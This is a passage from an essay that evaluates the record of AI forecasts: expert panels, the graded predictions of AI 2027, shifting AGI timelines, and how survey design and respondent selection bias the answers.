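The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and those who were too optimistic were mainly the heads of AI companies. Advances they expected within six months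 usually took six to 18 months.

This is only weak evidence that forecasters will keep underestimating AI. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many people, including Todd, expected it to slow down again, so most of the errors about AI's abilities may come from that one mistake. Forecasters also deserve limited credit for being right about GDP and jobs, because a forecast that next year will resemble this year is usually right even if the forecaster doesn't understand AI.

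The economists' forecast for AI use in 2030 already looks too low. If people used AI in 5.7% of working hours at the end of 2025, use has to grow by only about 15% a year to reach the forecast 10% by the end of 2029. In surveys of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, weekly use rose by 40% in about seven months.

#### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by the end of 2025, progress on the predictions they could measure was about 65% as fast as forecast. In July 2026, they raised this estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

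The average covers a wide range of results. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion predicted. Progress on METR's time horizon was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve one uses, because the originally published graph contained an error. AI had also sped up AI research less than predicted, which matters most for the later part of the story.

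In the story, AI surpasses the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this would take 35 months, until early 2028, and at 75% it would take 31 months, until late 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a somewhat later date than the 65% pace would give, because they thought computing power and staff numbers would grow more slowly.

A score of 75% is good for such a bold scenario, but the predictions for 2025 were the easy ones, because they cover less than a year and stay close to trends that people could already see. The scenario's most important claims, such as AI making algorithmic progress 50 times as fast, concern late 2027.

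#### Changing the date

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have moved their dates in both directions. Between 2024 and early 2026, their median forecast for AGI moved from 2027 to 2030, according to the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*. It then moved earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November they moved their forecasts earlier again.

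Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster whose revisions always go the same way could have predicted the next one and made it already. Some larger groups have done worse by this standard. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026. Forecasters there may have been surprised several times in a row, but repeated revisions in the same direction are a reason to suspect that the forecasts started out too late.

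The size of the revisions is more worrying. Lifland's date moved by well over a year in about three months. Kokotajlo's date moved partly because a new model impressed him. He had judged that AI could replace programmers once it could finish three-year tasks at an 80% success rate, and he cut that to one-year tasks. If the length of task AI can finish doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. These forecasts may be useful for deciding whether to prepare for very capable AI before 2030, but not for predicting whether it will arrive in 2027 or 2029.

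Forecasters have also long tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they made the forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions in which experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and much like those in predictions that had already failed. The expert panel's date of 2050 also falls within this range, since it was 24 years away when the panel answered. This is a reason not to put much weight on the exact year, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

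### Who answers, and what they are asked

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to take their survey, and 147 (about 3%) finished it. The survey took eight hours on average and paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour. Compared with the economists invited, those who took part were younger, more often European, and had fewer publications in leading journals. Only two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region barely changed the results, but it can't correct for interest in AI, and few people without that interest would spend a working day on these questions.

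Every group of forecasters has a weakness. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of AI but leave their definition of AGI unclear. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting current events over short periods, which may not prepare them well to predict something unprecedented. People who forecast AI for a living, such as the *AI 2027* team, usually chose the work because they think advanced AI is important and perhaps close.

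Company leaders also have money at stake. An AI company that expects AGI in two years can raise more capital than one that expects it in 20. Investors' spending doesn't independently confirm the forecast, since, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the companies that invest the most are often those that forecast the earliest dates. But company leaders' recent forecasts of AI's abilities have been more accurate than most, so it would be a mistake to dismiss them as marketing.

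AI company leaders' forecasts about jobs don't have a track record yet. In 2025, Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The economists' median forecast for 2030 is 6%, even with rapid AI progress. People who run AI companies learn early what the next model can do, but not how hospitals or insurers will respond to it.

The wording of a question can distort the answers even when the respondents are well chosen. The survey originally asked members of the expert panel what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. The first report treated their answers as the probabilities of those outcomes. But a member who was certain that progress would be slow, and expected 30% of the panel to disagree, should have answered 70% for slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report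 after readers pointed out the mistake, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The economists' survey asked for the probability of each scenario, but no scenario had AI hardly improving, so anyone who expected a plateau had to count it as slow progress. Each scenario also combined progress in desk work with progress in robotics, although the two may advance at very different speeds.

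To predict whether AI will remain a tool, forecasters would need to answer a narrower question, such as what share of accountants' work in 2026, measured in hours, will be done by AI in 2036 without anyone reviewing each result. They could answer the same question for care workers, and give separate odds that AI will be able to do the work and that employers will let it.
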